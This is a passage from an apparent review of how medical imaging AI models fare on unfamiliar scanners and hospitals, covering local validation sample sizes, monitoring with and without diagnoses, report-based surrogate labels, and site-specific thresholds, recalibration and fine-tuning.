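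The kind of scanner matters too. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* describes an earlier model trained on 806 examinations from one institution, all on scanners from the same maker. Adding 204 examinations from a second institution did not improve its performance at either institution. The size of the training set mattered more than the variety of scanners or institutions, at least among scanners from one maker.

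Training on more scanners should help more where images vary more from scanner to scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that a change of scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. On average, the losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. Developers of a CT model may therefore gain little from adding data from more scanners, though they may still need a wider range of patients.

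Adding a site can also harm performance, even at hospitals in the training data. *When More is Less* (2023) describes models trained on chest X-rays from one or two hospitals. It divides patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and measures accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Adding the second hospital sometimes lowered this worst-group accuracy. The danger is the same as in the pooled pneumonia model, where the hospital predicted the disease, and collecting more scans from the same two hospitals does not remove it.

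### Foundation models on unseen scanners

Foundation models learn from far more sites than any single project can recruit, so they should be the most likely to benefit from breadth, but the results depend on the task. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* reports a test on mammograms from four countries. The models had trained on one American dataset, and none kept its AUC on the three outside datasets. Mammo-FM, a foundation model for mammography, beat ResNet-50, an older general-purpose network, only on extremely dense breasts (0.870 against 0.842), and with 140 cases this could be chance.

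In *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, Akebli and Della Mea (2026) tested ten pathology foundation models on two tasks. They kept the models fixed and trained only a small classifier on the models' features. One task was to tell bowel cancer from benign tissue on 499 slides. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.990 on this task in ordinary cross-validation, and the AUC fell by no more than 0.01 when they left out a medical centre or a scanner.

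The other task was to sort small images from 583 breast cancer slides into four tissue types. The slides came from five centres and seven scanner models. The table shows how many percentage points the ten models lost, from the least affected to the most.

| Measure | Centre left out | Scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 6.9 to 14.0 | 13.6 to 19.5 |
| Accuracy | 3.6 to 8.8 | 5.6 to 10.9 |
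| AUC | 1.6 to 3.8 | 1.7 to 3.7 |

Akebli and Della Mea conclude that a new scanner is harder for these models than a new centre, but the F1 scores probably exaggerate the difference. One of the seven scanners had no images of invasive cancer, and software often gives a missing class an F1 score of zero. If that happened here, it would have lowered the average score for invasive cancer by a seventh, or about 12 points if the score was otherwise around 0.85. The models did lose 10 to 14 points more on invasive cancer when a scanner was left out than when a centre was. A missing class does not affect accuracy in this way, and accuracy fell by only about two points more for scanners than for centres.

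Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. The most serious mistake was labelling non-invasive growths as invasive cancer, and models differed greatly in how often they made it on a new scanner. In ordinary cross-validation, Virchow2, the most robust model overall, did this for 2.8% of non-invasive images and Phikon-v2 for 3.9%. When the scanner was left out of training, the rates rose to 14.1% and 30.4%. Phikon-v2 had lost little performance at new hospitals in the lymph node test, so a foundation model's success on one task is poor evidence that it will work well with a new scanner on another.

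## Can a hospital detect a failure with the data it has?

Models can perform worse on unfamiliar scanners even after broad training, so hospitals have good reason to test a model on their own patients. But the test protects those patients only if it can reveal a failure, which depends mainly on how many of them have the disease.

### How many diseased patients a test needs

A hospital measures sensitivity on its diseased patients alone. If the model finds a share $p$ of $n$ such patients, the standard error is

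$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the true sensitivity plausibly lies within about two standard errors of $p$. With 100 diseased patients and a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the hospital knows the sensitivity to within about 6 points. With 20 patients, it knows it only to within about 13.

At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital has to scan about 10,000 people to find 100 with the disease. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the general formula for the number of scans:

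$$N = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2 \times \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. They suggest aiming for a margin of at most 5 points either way. For a sensitivity of 90%, that takes about 138 diseased patients, which means 13,800 scans in a screening programme with a prevalence of 1% but only 460 in a specialist clinic with a prevalence of 30%.

The table assumes a prevalence of 1%. Its last column gives a hospital's chance of detecting that a model advertised as 90% sensitive is really 80% sensitive, using a test that wrongly fails a good model at most 5% of the time.

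| Diseased patients | Scans | Margin for a sensitivity of 90% | Margin for an AUC of 0.85 | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | ±13 points | ±0.09 | 37% |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±6 points | ±0.04 | 87% |
| 200 | 20,000 | ±4 points | ±0.03 | 99% |

With 20 diseased patients, the hospital would probably not detect a doubling in the number of cases the model misses. A clinic that scans 5,000 people a year would need two years to collect 100 cases, and it may have upgraded its scanner by then.

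A hospital can shorten the wait by using stored scans. It can pull scans of 100 known cancers from its archive and add a sample from healthy patients, instead of running the model on all 10,000 scans. The archive still has to be large enough to contain 100 known cancers, and the hospital can only select cancers that somebody found, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. Ten thousand screening scans include about 9,900 from healthy people, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 0.6 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore find out quickly whether a model raises too many false alarms, but not whether it misses disease.

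### Rules of thumb and newer methods

Statisticians often advise at least 100 cases, and preferably 200, in the smaller class, which is usually the diseased patients. The advice comes partly from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, in which Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and checked how reliably each size measured the performance of six published models. Others prefer more than 250 cases, a figure that *External validation of clinical prediction models* attributes to the statistician Ewout Steyerberg.

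The precision of an AUC estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, because adding patients to the larger one soon stops helping. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, a hospital can estimate an AUC of 0.85 to within about 0.05. Adding 9,800 healthy patients only narrows that margin to about 0.04.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider the rule a starting point but warn that it can give too small or too large a sample, because precision also depends on the model and its patients. They simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts which patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate in hospital. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.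 A hospital running one such test could easily have concluded that a perfectly calibrated model needed correcting.

One recommended method is to calculate the sample size separately for each performance measure and use the largest result. Researchers need the expected prevalence, the expected performance and the spread of predicted risks, which they can usually take from the model's original study. For a model predicting deterioration in COVID-19 patients, the required sample was 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate, about twice the number of deteriorations that the more cautious rule of thumb requires.

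Statisticians are still refining these methods. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) gives a direct formula for the sample size needed to estimate the AUC, which previously had to be found by trial and error on a computer. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) accounts for uncertainty about the model's performance and estimates how much the decision about whether to use it would improve with more data. In a case study, this approach required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. That is encouraging for small hospitals, which mainly need to decide whether to switch a model on, but data sufficient for that decision may be too few to set a good threshold.

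### What a small hospital can still learn

A small hospital can check calibration in the large, which means comparing the total number of cases the model predicts with the number that occur. The observed-to-expected ratio has a standard error, on the logarithmic scale, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{\pi N}}$$

A hospital can check whether a model overstates or understates risk by dividing the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted. With 20 cases among 2,000 patients, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is about 0.22, so the hospital knows the ratio to within a factor of about 1.5. If the model predicted 60 cases and 20 occurred, the ratio would be 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.52, and the hospital could be confident that the model was overstating risk.

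A hospital can measure a model's alert rate without knowing any diagnoses. Four hundred scans are enough to estimate an alert rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points. In the Swiss mammography study, the model flagged mammograms from Siemens machines nearly five times as often as those from Philips machines. A hundred mammograms from each would very probably have been enough to reveal the difference, but not to show which machine's images the model handled correctly.

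Gross errors are even easier to find. If a fault affects a share $q$ of scans, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen scans is $1-(1-q)^n$. In the fibrosis study, the software that cropped liver scans left a quarter of the crops empty, so checking ten of them would have given a 94% chance of spotting the mistake. Checking sixty scans gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one scan in 20. Software can do part of this work. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a set of automated checks for chest X-rays, built and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries.

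### Monitoring without diagnoses

Hospitals can also monitor a model by comparing new data with a reference set, usually scans from a period when the model worked well. They can compare the images or the model's scores.

To compare images, software first reduces each one to a list of features. It can then measure the distance between the old and new groups, test statistically whether each feature has changed, or train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does better than guessing, the images have changed.

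Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, showed that such a change may be harmless. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. It classifies a piece of tissue by comparing the image with two short descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue. The test images came from the Camelyon17 collection, which was not used to train the model. Three hospitals with the same make of scanner served as the reference, and two others with different scanners served as the new sites. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site, each with equal numbers of tumour and normal images.

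| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift, MMD and Wasserstein distances | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times normal variation |
| Image shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By every measure, the images at both hospitals were very different from the reference. The AUC fell sharply at one hospital and rose slightly at the other, where by one measure the shift was twice as large. An alarm based on the images would have correctly flagged the first hospital but raised a false alarm at the second.

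The confidence index measures how far the predicted probabilities $p_i$ are from 0.5 on average:

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - 0.5 \rvert$$

The index is 0 if the model is always undecided and 1 if the model is always certain. It rose and fell with the AUC, so Guan and Zhou recommend using image comparisons as an early warning and the index to judge whether the model is failing.

The evidence for the index is thin because the 40 batches came from only two hospitals. An indicator that moved up or down at random would be right for both hospitals one time in four. The index also depends on case mix, which the researchers held constant. If its average is 0.9 for normal images and 0.6 for tumours, a drop in the share of tumours from 50% to 10% raises the index from 0.75 to 0.87, although the model is no better. The index also does not fall when the model is confidently wrong.

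A model can also become less accurate with no visible change in the images or scores. This can happen through concept shift, for example if new guidelines change what counts as disease.

A failure can also go undetected because it affects a small group of patients. Suppose a model alerts on 10% of screening scans, 1% of patients have cancer, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. The alert rate drops only to 9.55%, and a hospital monitoring that rate alone would need about 35,000 scans for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it knew the diagnoses, it would almost certainly detect the fall in sensitivity from 2,000 scans, which would include about 20 cancers.

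### Two questions, two tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose that hospitals treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as two separate hypothesis tests. The first compares the distribution of the data before deployment, $p_0$, with the distribution afterwards, $p_1$:

$$H_0: p_0 = p_1 \qquad\qquad H_1: p_0 \neq p_1$$

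The second compares the model's performance, $M_0$ and $M_1$, such as its accuracy in each period:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest loss the hospital considers acceptable. If the first test finds a change, the hospital runs the second. If performance has fallen too far, staff identify the patients affected, collect diagnoses for them and recalibrate the model.

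Using two tests is clearer than using a single alarm, because a hospital that replaces a scanner will expect the first test to find a change and can go straight to the second. Fixing the error rates in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, so even an imperfect procedure would be an improvement for most tools.

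The second test needs diagnoses, however, and so does any test for concept shift. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of diagnoses as an open problem. They suggest labeling the most informative patients and checking the results as they accumulate, instead of waiting for a full sample.

Their second test also assumes that the model is acceptable until the data prove otherwise, which favours the model at small hospitals. With 20 diseased patients, a model whose sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80% would pass 63% of the time. A hospital could instead keep the model only if the data show that its sensitivity is above 80%. But then a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only 12% of the time with 20 diseased patients, compared with 88% with 100. Neither version is dependable at a small hospital, so the hospital has to decide whether keeping a worsened model or rejecting a good one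 would do more harm.

### Radiology reports in place of diagnoses

For many findings, the quickest substitute for a confirmed diagnosis is the radiologist's report. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects these reports from participating hospitals, along with the model's results, patient demographics and scan details, after the hospitals remove almost everything that could identify a patient. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a commercial language model then answers a fixed question about each report, such as whether the radiologist describes bleeding in the skull. The college calls the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks it, and acknowledges that language models can be overconfident or make things up.

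The registry calculates how often these labels agree with the imaging model's results. Each month, the hospital can see its agreement rate for each tool beside the national rate (ACR, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*, 2025). If disagreements increase, staff can trace the cases to their own patients and look for the cause.

Small hospitals can use the registry without a data scientist to write the analysis or a radiologist to label scans. Fees start at $1,500 for a site with up to five radiologists, plus $500 to register. The registry covers 12 uses, including bleeding in the skull, blood clots in the lung and breast density. Most are findings that a radiologist can describe on the day of the scan. The method would work poorly for cancers that everyone missed at screening, because the radiologist's report would call the scan clear.

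The rate at which a model agrees with radiology reports can hide a serious failure. In a hospital where 5% of head scans show a bleed, a model that detects bleeding with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would agree with perfectly accurate reports on 94.8% of scans. If its sensitivity halved to 45%, agreement would fall only to 92.5%. With 500 scans a month, chance alone moves the rate by about 2 points either way, so the drop could easily go unnoticed in a single month's figure. Measuring agreement only on scans with a reported bleed would reveal it much sooner.

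For the national benchmark, the user guide describes a confidence interval around the national rate, but a hospital would need a prediction interval to judge whether its own rate is unusual.

### Where the reports mislead

Errors by the language model can make a good imaging tool look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the language model labels all 50 reports correctly but also labels 2% of the others as positive. That adds 19 false positives. A perfect detector would flag only 50 of the 69 labelled cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 72%.

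Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, used nine language models to label the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, then scored a commercial bleeding detector against the labels. The detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 with labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with a majority vote of all nine models. The detector's results were the same both times, so a registry that switched language models could see an apparent improvement or decline in every tool it monitors.

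Two radiologists on the team also read 1,726 of the reports and judged 14% too vague or incomplete to classify. On the rest, the best language model found 85% of the bleeds, and 78% of its positive labels were correct. Many of its errors occurred because the instructions did not exclude scalp swelling, which models often counted as bleeding inside the skull.

These figures probably understate how well language models do on ordinary reports, because the radiologists mostly reviewed cases where the labels and the detector disagreed. In an earlier study described by Flanders and colleagues, reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen scans that a detector had flagged and found only one mistake by the language model. Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025) gives a precision of 90% and a recall of 87% for GPT-4 on more than 400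 reports. The college's FAQs and its May 2026 announcement give no such figures for Assess-AI.

Hospitals can check the labels with modest effort. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) evaluated a commercial bleeding detector against labels that GPT-4o had assigned to 52,719 head scan reports. Three trainee radiologists annotated 500 exams by hand, and senior radiologists settled the labels for 100 of them. The team kept those 100 reports for testing GPT-4o and used the other 400 to improve its instructions.

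The radiologist may also have seen the AI's result before writing the report, a weakness that a more accurate language model would not fix. In the study by Flanders and colleagues, every result was available when the radiologist wrote the report. If a radiologist accepts a false alert, the report records a bleed and the error counts as agreement. In a prospective study led by Cody Savage at the University of Maryland and described in Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists had lower specificity with a bleeding detector than without one. Using a detector may therefore change what radiologists write.

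Radiologists and the AI can also miss the same things without influencing each other. Suppose that out of 1,000 bleeds, the AI misses 100 and the radiologists miss 50. If 40 of those 50 are faint bleeds that the AI also missed, the reports contain 950 bleeds and the AI found 890 of them. Its sensitivity appears to be 93.7%, but it is 90%. The 10 bleeds that the AI found and the radiologists missed count as false alarms.

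A hospital can limit both problems by asking a radiologist who has not seen the AI's result to reread a random sample of scans, including some on which the AI and the report agree. The registry's dashboards highlight disagreements, so they don't show errors that the AI and the report share. An earlier proposal, *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring* (2020), would reuse the links that radiologists place between a sentence in the report and a spot on the image. These links could show whether the radiologist and the AI marked the same thing, but they would not reveal a bleed that both missed.

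### Changing the scan to find where a model fails

A hospital can alter existing scans to imitate different scanner settings and see when the model starts to fail, without waiting for new patients. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) tried this with a publicly available model that detects lung nodules on CT scans. The 21 test scans contained 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. Soliman added random noise to imitate lower radiation doses and averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones.

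| Scan | Nodules found (of 126) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Lower dose (two levels) | 53 and 52 | 42.1% and 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

With noise or 3 mm slices, the model missed only four or five more nodules, too few to be sure of an effect. With 5 mm slices it missed 24 more, and detection was worse at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Thick slices blend a small nodule with the tissue above and below it. A hospital that stores chest scans in 5 mm slices could learn from this, before testing the model on its own patients, that it should send the model thinner slices.

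The method needs few patients because each one serves as their own control. The anatomy and the diagnosis stay the same, so any difference in the result comes from the altered setting. A hospital could run the test on its own scans without knowing the diagnoses, since a model whose answer changes when only the slice thickness changes has given at least one wrong answer.

Soliman's results show how a stress test works more than how good the model is. The model's sensitivity of 45% on unaltered scans is suspiciously low, because its training collection, LUNA16, comes from the same public database as the test scans and may have contained some of them. In one patient with ten nodules, the model found nothing. The test set-up may therefore have been at fault. Soliman also notes that adding noise to a finished image does not fully reproduce a low-dose scan, and that the "3 mm" slices were really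 2.5 mm. This kind of stress test covers only the settings that someone thinks to vary, and it can't show how a model handles a hospital's mix of patients.

### Pooling results across hospitals

Ten hospitals with 20 diseased patients each have 200 between them, enough for a fairly precise average sensitivity. The average does not show whether the model works at any one of the ten, but it can improve each hospital's own estimate. If $\hat\theta$ is the sensitivity a hospital measured, $s$ its standard error, $\mu$ the average over all hospitals and $\tau$ the typical distance of a hospital's true sensitivity from that average, the improved estimate is

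$$w\,\hat\theta + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

ComBat borrows strength in the same way to correct scanner shifts. Suppose a hospital's model finds 14 of 20 cases (70%), while the average is 90%, $\tau$ is 5 points and $s$ is 10.2 points. Then $w$ is 0.19 and the improved estimate is 86%, with a margin of about 9 points instead of 20. But if the model really finds only 70% of the hospital's cases, perhaps because of an unusual scanner, the estimate is falsely reassuring.

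Grouping hospitals by equipment reduces that danger, because a scanner effect should be similar wherever the same machine and software are used. In the Swiss study, the sensitivity estimate for Philips machines was based on 35 cancers, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 48% to 81%. Pooling four programmes with 35 cancers each and the same sensitivity would have narrowed the range to about 58% to 74%. Assess-AI already collects details of scanners, protocols and software versions, so its data could be used for such comparisons.

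Pooling also requires hospitals to have results to share, and many do not. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not yet monitoring their tools, mostly because the tools were still in early testing. The study recommends regional networks to support small hospitals. Even at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice, Cook, Klug and colleagues found few published accounts of practical monitoring to learn from (*State of the AI*, 2026).

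## Should every site run the same model?

A hospital that finds that a model performs badly on its patients can stop using it or change it. Some people would keep a single fixed model and use it only where tests show it works, while others would give each site a version fitted to its own scanners and patients.

### The case for one fixed model

When hospitals all run the same model, their results can be combined to evaluate it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers one AI system and 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

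No single site screened enough women to show this benefit. An average site screened about 21,700 women with the AI and 16,900 without it. At that size, chance alone can shift the difference between the two groups by about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women either way, which is more than the benefit. If each site had run its own version, nobody would know which versions helped.

A fixed model also needs fewer fairness checks. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers for each patient group, such as an age band or ethnic group. Twelve fitted versions would each need their own sample for every group.

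Supporters of a fixed model accept that it won't work everywhere and would use it only where it does. In the Swiss mammography study, Blum and colleagues repeated their analysis without the Philips machines. With one threshold for the Siemens and GE machines, the AI alone would have found 4.91 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.85 for the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. But it would have flagged about 23% of the women, four times the share that the radiologists discussed in conference, and the quarter of women screened on Philips machines would have gone without AI.

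### The case for fitting

Supporters of fitting the model to each site can reply that a fixed model does not behave the same way at every site, because a scanner that shifts the scores in effect moves the threshold. Leaving the model unchanged therefore also determines how many cancers it misses at that site, even though nobody chose that number.

Some evidence suggests that fitting a model to each site helps. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals fit to their own patients, did better than the first at all four health systems that tested it, although Epic had made other changes too.

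When a model is fitted to each site, less evidence supports each version, but researchers can study the fitting procedure instead. If thirty hospitals follow the same written procedure and the resulting versions all work well, the next hospital has good reason to trust it. This only helps hospitals with enough data to carry out the procedure, and fitting methods differ greatly in how much data they need.

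### Moving the threshold

Resetting the threshold changes one number but not the model's weights. In an early example from the Grampian region of Scotland, a commercial model assessed 55,916 screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. The model had an AUC of 0.95, but at the threshold its maker had preset, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women.

The maker then set new thresholds using about 16,000 of the examinations, including 200 with cancer. It needed two thresholds because a software upgrade on the mammography machines had roughly tripled the model's recall rate. With these thresholds, the model would have recalled 13.0% of the other women and caught 91.4% of their screen-detected cancers, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first human reader.

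Blum and colleagues looked for the best threshold for each of three makes of machine, meaning the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The best single threshold for all three was 23.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Women flagged at the machine's own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
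| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity at the machine's own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of two radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Separate thresholds cut the overall share of flagged women from 18.6% to 12.7%. On the Siemens machines, they flagged about 1,250 fewer healthy women but missed two more cancers. A programme more concerned about missed cancers would choose a lower threshold.

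With the new threshold, the AI caught four more of the 35 cancers on the Philips machines but still did much worse than the radiologists. The comparison favours the radiologists, since 33 of those cancers were in the data only because radiologists had found them. However, the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the AI would probably do somewhat worse on other women.

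In London, each of the two screening services had its own threshold from the start. When Kelly and colleagues reset both, the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service but only to 10% at the other. Their target was at most two percentage points above the first human reader's recall rate, which was then 4.7% at both services, so the second service missed it by about three points. The equipment probably contributed. In the team's older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

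Kelly's team used the recall rate because the women's diagnoses were not yet available. This is reasonable when the new patients resemble the old ones but dangerous otherwise. For example, if 20% of a clinic's patients have the disease and the clinic sets a threshold that flags 10% of all its patients, it will miss at least half of the cases.

Using diagnoses avoids that mistake but adds noise. Suppose a hospital has 20 known cancers and sets the threshold at the score that catches 18 of them. On average, that threshold will catch 86% of future cancers, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With 200 known cancers and a threshold that catches 180, the range narrows to 85–93%. A small hospital may therefore do worse with its own threshold than with the shared one.

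One compromise is to set thresholds by equipment instead of by hospital. The machines in the British mammography audit had between 14 and 49 combinations of model and software version. Collecting 100 cancers for each combination would take at least 1,400, which a national programme could supply but a clinic could not. Some software versions may produce the same images and could share a threshold.

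A new threshold can fully correct any scanner effect that keeps patients in the same order, such as one that moves every score by the same amount. It can't improve the order, so the AUC stays the same. A single threshold per machine also can't correct for differences between women scanned on that machine, such as X-ray exposure. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) tested a combination of leading AI models from a public competition on 28,278 mammograms. The AI's specificity fell by 4.5 points for each standard deviation increase in exposure, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly.

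### Recalibrating the risk

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risk as well as the point at which staff act on it. Write $p$ for the model's predicted risk and $p'$ for the corrected one. Logistic recalibration uses the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The intercept $a$ moves all the predictions up or down, and the slope $b$ spreads them out or brings them closer together. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the predictions stay the same. A hospital estimates both by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients' outcomes.

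If only the prevalence differs, and diseased and healthy patients look the same at both sites, the slope stays at 1. The hospital can then calculate the intercept without fitting anything:

$$a = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

An alert from the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity meant a 79% risk in a clinic with a prevalence of 30%. For a screening programme with a prevalence of 1%, the correction is $a = -4.60 + 0.85 = -3.75$. The log-odds of a 79% risk are 1.32, so the corrected log-odds are $1.32 - 3.75 = -2.43$. This is a risk of 8%, which matches the share of alerts that are correct there. A doctor in the screening programme who acts at a 10% risk would therefore act only on original predictions of about 82% or higher.

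The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme. With $a=0$ and $b=0.5$, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 25%. Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept, because the hospital needs outcomes for patients at low, middle and high risk.

Recalibration would also make scores easier to interpret. Radiologists in the Swiss programme read images from several makes of machine. A score of 20 is above the best threshold for Philips and far below the one for Siemens, and Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who does not know this could dismiss a suspicious Philips image. If the software converted each machine's scores into a risk, a 5% risk would mean the same thing for every machine. Kelly and colleagues suggest studying whether a calibration step would make it easier to set consistent thresholds across sites.

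Recalibration can correct for a change in prevalence, a constant scanner offset, predictions that are too extreme, and a labelling change that raises or lowers the disease rate evenly. Neither recalibration nor a new threshold can help a model that no longer distinguishes diseased patients from healthy ones. A hospital with two dissimilar scanners needs a separate correction for each, because a single correction fitted to both may be wrong for both.

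### Fine-tuning on local labels

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a hospital's own labelled images, so it can change how the model ranks patients. To keep a small dataset from changing the model too much, developers can retrain only the last layer or use the FedProx penalty, which increases as the model's weights move away from the shared weights.

When a scanner makes disease look unfamiliar to a shared model, the natural remedy is to retrain the model with more images from that scanner. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI they studied did badly on Philips images because it had learned from too few of them. An executive at its maker, iCAD, said that most of the roughly six million training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing or quality could also be responsible. If the cause is too few training images, retraining the shared model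 with more Philips images would help every Philips site without a separate version for each.

Kelly and colleagues similarly expect that new thresholds will be enough for moderate drift, but that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

Fine-tuning can also repair concept shift, because the model learns the hospital's own labelling standard. In the liver fibrosis audit, 40 labelled patients from a new scanner greatly improved a model on that scanner but helped much less on another. However, fine-tuning can't help if a scan is too blurred to show the disease.

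Fine-tuning on local data may also teach the model new shortcuts. If portable X-rays at a hospital mostly come from very ill patients, the model can learn to treat a portable X-ray as a sign of illness. This would improve its scores on local tests until the hospital changed when it used portable X-rays. A model tuned for a new scanner may also work less well on the old one, so a hospital that uses both has to test the model on both.

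A hospital that fine-tunes a model has to test it on patients it didn't use for training. If it has 100 cancers and trains on 50, it can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 8 percentage points, compared with about 6 if it tested on all 100. Smaller hospitals have fewer cancers to test on, so it is harder for them to tell whether fine-tuning helped.

### Adapting without labels

Some methods adapt a model as patients arrive, without waiting for diagnoses. They require the least from the hospital but rely heavily on assumptions about what has changed.

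A simple method estimates the new prevalence from the alert rate $A$ and then recalibrates. If the sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the old site, then

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{A - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, an alert rate of 34% correctly gives a prevalence of 30%. The formula fails badly when a different scanner causes the change in alert rate. With the Swiss AI's overall sensitivity and specificity at the shared threshold, it would estimate a cancer prevalence of 8% among women on Siemens machines and minus 20% among those on Philips machines. The true figure was about 0.6% on both.

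In *The Mean is the Mirage*, Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate method that combines several copies of a model, each fine-tuned at a different hospital, for use at a new hospital that has no labels.

Federated averaging, which averages the weights of the sites' copies of a model, can fail because the copies have drifted apart. If two weight vectors have the same length and the angle between them is $\vartheta$, their average is only $\cos(\vartheta/2)$ times as long. At 90 degrees it is 29% shorter, which weakens the model's output. In a test on photographs, cartoons and sketches, the copies differed most in the last layer, which turns features into a classification. Hospitals that each fine-tune their own version may therefore find it hard to merge them later.

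Instead, the method weights each copy by its confidence on the current batch of 32 images. For an image to which a copy gives probabilities $p_c$ for the possible classes, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The software averages each copy's $H$ over the batch and weights the copy in proportion to 1 divided by that average. If three copies have average entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, they get weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. The software merges the copies in those proportions, with a separate set of proportions for the last layer, and uses the merged model to classify the batch. It repeats this for each batch.

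The method had the highest accuracy on all five medical datasets in the study, but only one of them, Messidor, tests it on a new hospital. The groups in the others were different tumour types, cancer types, scan directions or image artefacts such as hairs and rulers. Messidor has 1,200 photographs of the retina from three centres, graded for diabetic eye disease. With one of the two network designs, the method graded only 52.3% of them correctly, compared with 49.5% for simple averaging and 51.8% for the best alternative. That is about 34 more images than simple averaging and about seven more than the best alternative, and a gain of seven could easily be luck.

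The method assumes that the most confident copy is the most suitable, but a copy can be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar scanner, as Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge. The model also changes with every batch, so a patient's result can depend on which other patients were scanned that day. A hospital could validate the merging procedure, but it would have no fixed model to test.

### Who may change a cleared model

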